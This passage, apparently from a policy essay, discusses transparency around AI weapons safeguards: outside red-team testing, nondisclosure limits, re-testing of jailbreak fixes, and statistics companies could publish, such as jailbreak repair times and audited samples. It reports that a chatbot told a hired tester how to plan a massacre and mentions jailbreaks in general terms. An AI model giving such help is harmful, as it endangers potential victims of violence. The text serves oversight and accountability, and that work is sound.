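Outside testers can attack the model themselves, so they don't have to rely on the company's account, but they may not be free to publish what they find. An AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a chatbot before its release. In summer 2025, the chatbot told him how to plan a massacre, according to The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026). Método Viral reports that the company then added some safeguards, which Relman considered inadequate.

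A nondisclosure agreement prevents Relman from naming the chatbot, so other testers can't check whether the company fixed the problem, and the public can't check either side's account. The company also can't easily defend itself in public, because doing so would identify its product.

Outside tests also go out of date. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, when scientists shared alarming answers from AI models with reporters, developers responded that many of the tests had used older models and that newer ones would refuse some of the most serious requests. To check this, outsiders would need to send the original prompts to a newer model, but the testers have good reason not to publish them. Someone therefore has to keep a private set of prompts and run it on each new version, as SecureBio does for biology.

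A company's report and an outside test are most useful when they cover the same weakness. If a company says it has fixed a jailbreak, the person who found it can try it again and report whether it still works. UK AISI did this with ChatGPT agent over several rounds. For most jailbreaks, the public hears at most that the company fixed them.

### What companies could safely publish

Companies can publish counts without helping attackers. OpenAI already publishes them for government requests. It reported that in the second half of 2025 it received ten emergency requests for user data and disclosed data in response to one. Those numbers show how readily the company hands over data in an emergency, and nobody can use them to avoid detection.

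OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and then another every six months. According to TecnoAndroid's *ChatGPT, stretta sui contenuti violenti e tutele per i minori*, the reports will include anonymised examples, data and the countermeasures the company has taken. They cover violence prevention in general, so they may not give separate figures for weapons.

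A useful report on weapons safeguards could include:

- how many jailbreaks people reported and how many the company confirmed
- the median and longest times from report to repair
- how many accounts the company banned, with separate figures for CBRN and conventional weapons
- how many cases it referred to the police, and for what kind of danger
- how long any safeguard was switched off by mistake, and how much traffic it missed
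- how many users appealed against a ban and how many succeeded

The longest repair time matters because a median can hide the worst cases. Suppose a company repairs 12 jailbreaks, ten in five days each and two in 60 days each. The median is five days and the average is about 14, but an attacker who found one of the two slow cases would have had two months to use it.

Publishing even a bare count of unrepaired jailbreaks could encourage attackers to look for them. But a company that reports only completed repairs can make its figures look better by leaving the hardest problems unsolved. It could instead give a regulator the open cases in confidence and add each one to the public figures once it has repaired the weakness. Publishing a very small count might also alert a suspect, so a company that had investigated only one nuclear case in six months could write "fewer than five" instead.

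Bounty hunters could check some of these figures, because they know when they reported a jailbreak and can see when it stops working. Companies could let them publish those two dates without describing the attack. This small exception to the secrecy that Gleave complains about would make repair times much harder to misstate.

For cases that have to stay secret, an independent auditor could read a random sample. If a company misdescribed 5% of its cases, the chance that 60 randomly chosen cases would all be accurate is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. So if the auditor finds no errors in 60 cases, the true error rate is probably below 5%, and the public can learn this without seeing any conversations. The auditor would have to choose the sample and see the complete records. The audit could cover only cases the company had recorded, so finding misuse the company missed would still require testing the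 safeguards and searching stored traffic.
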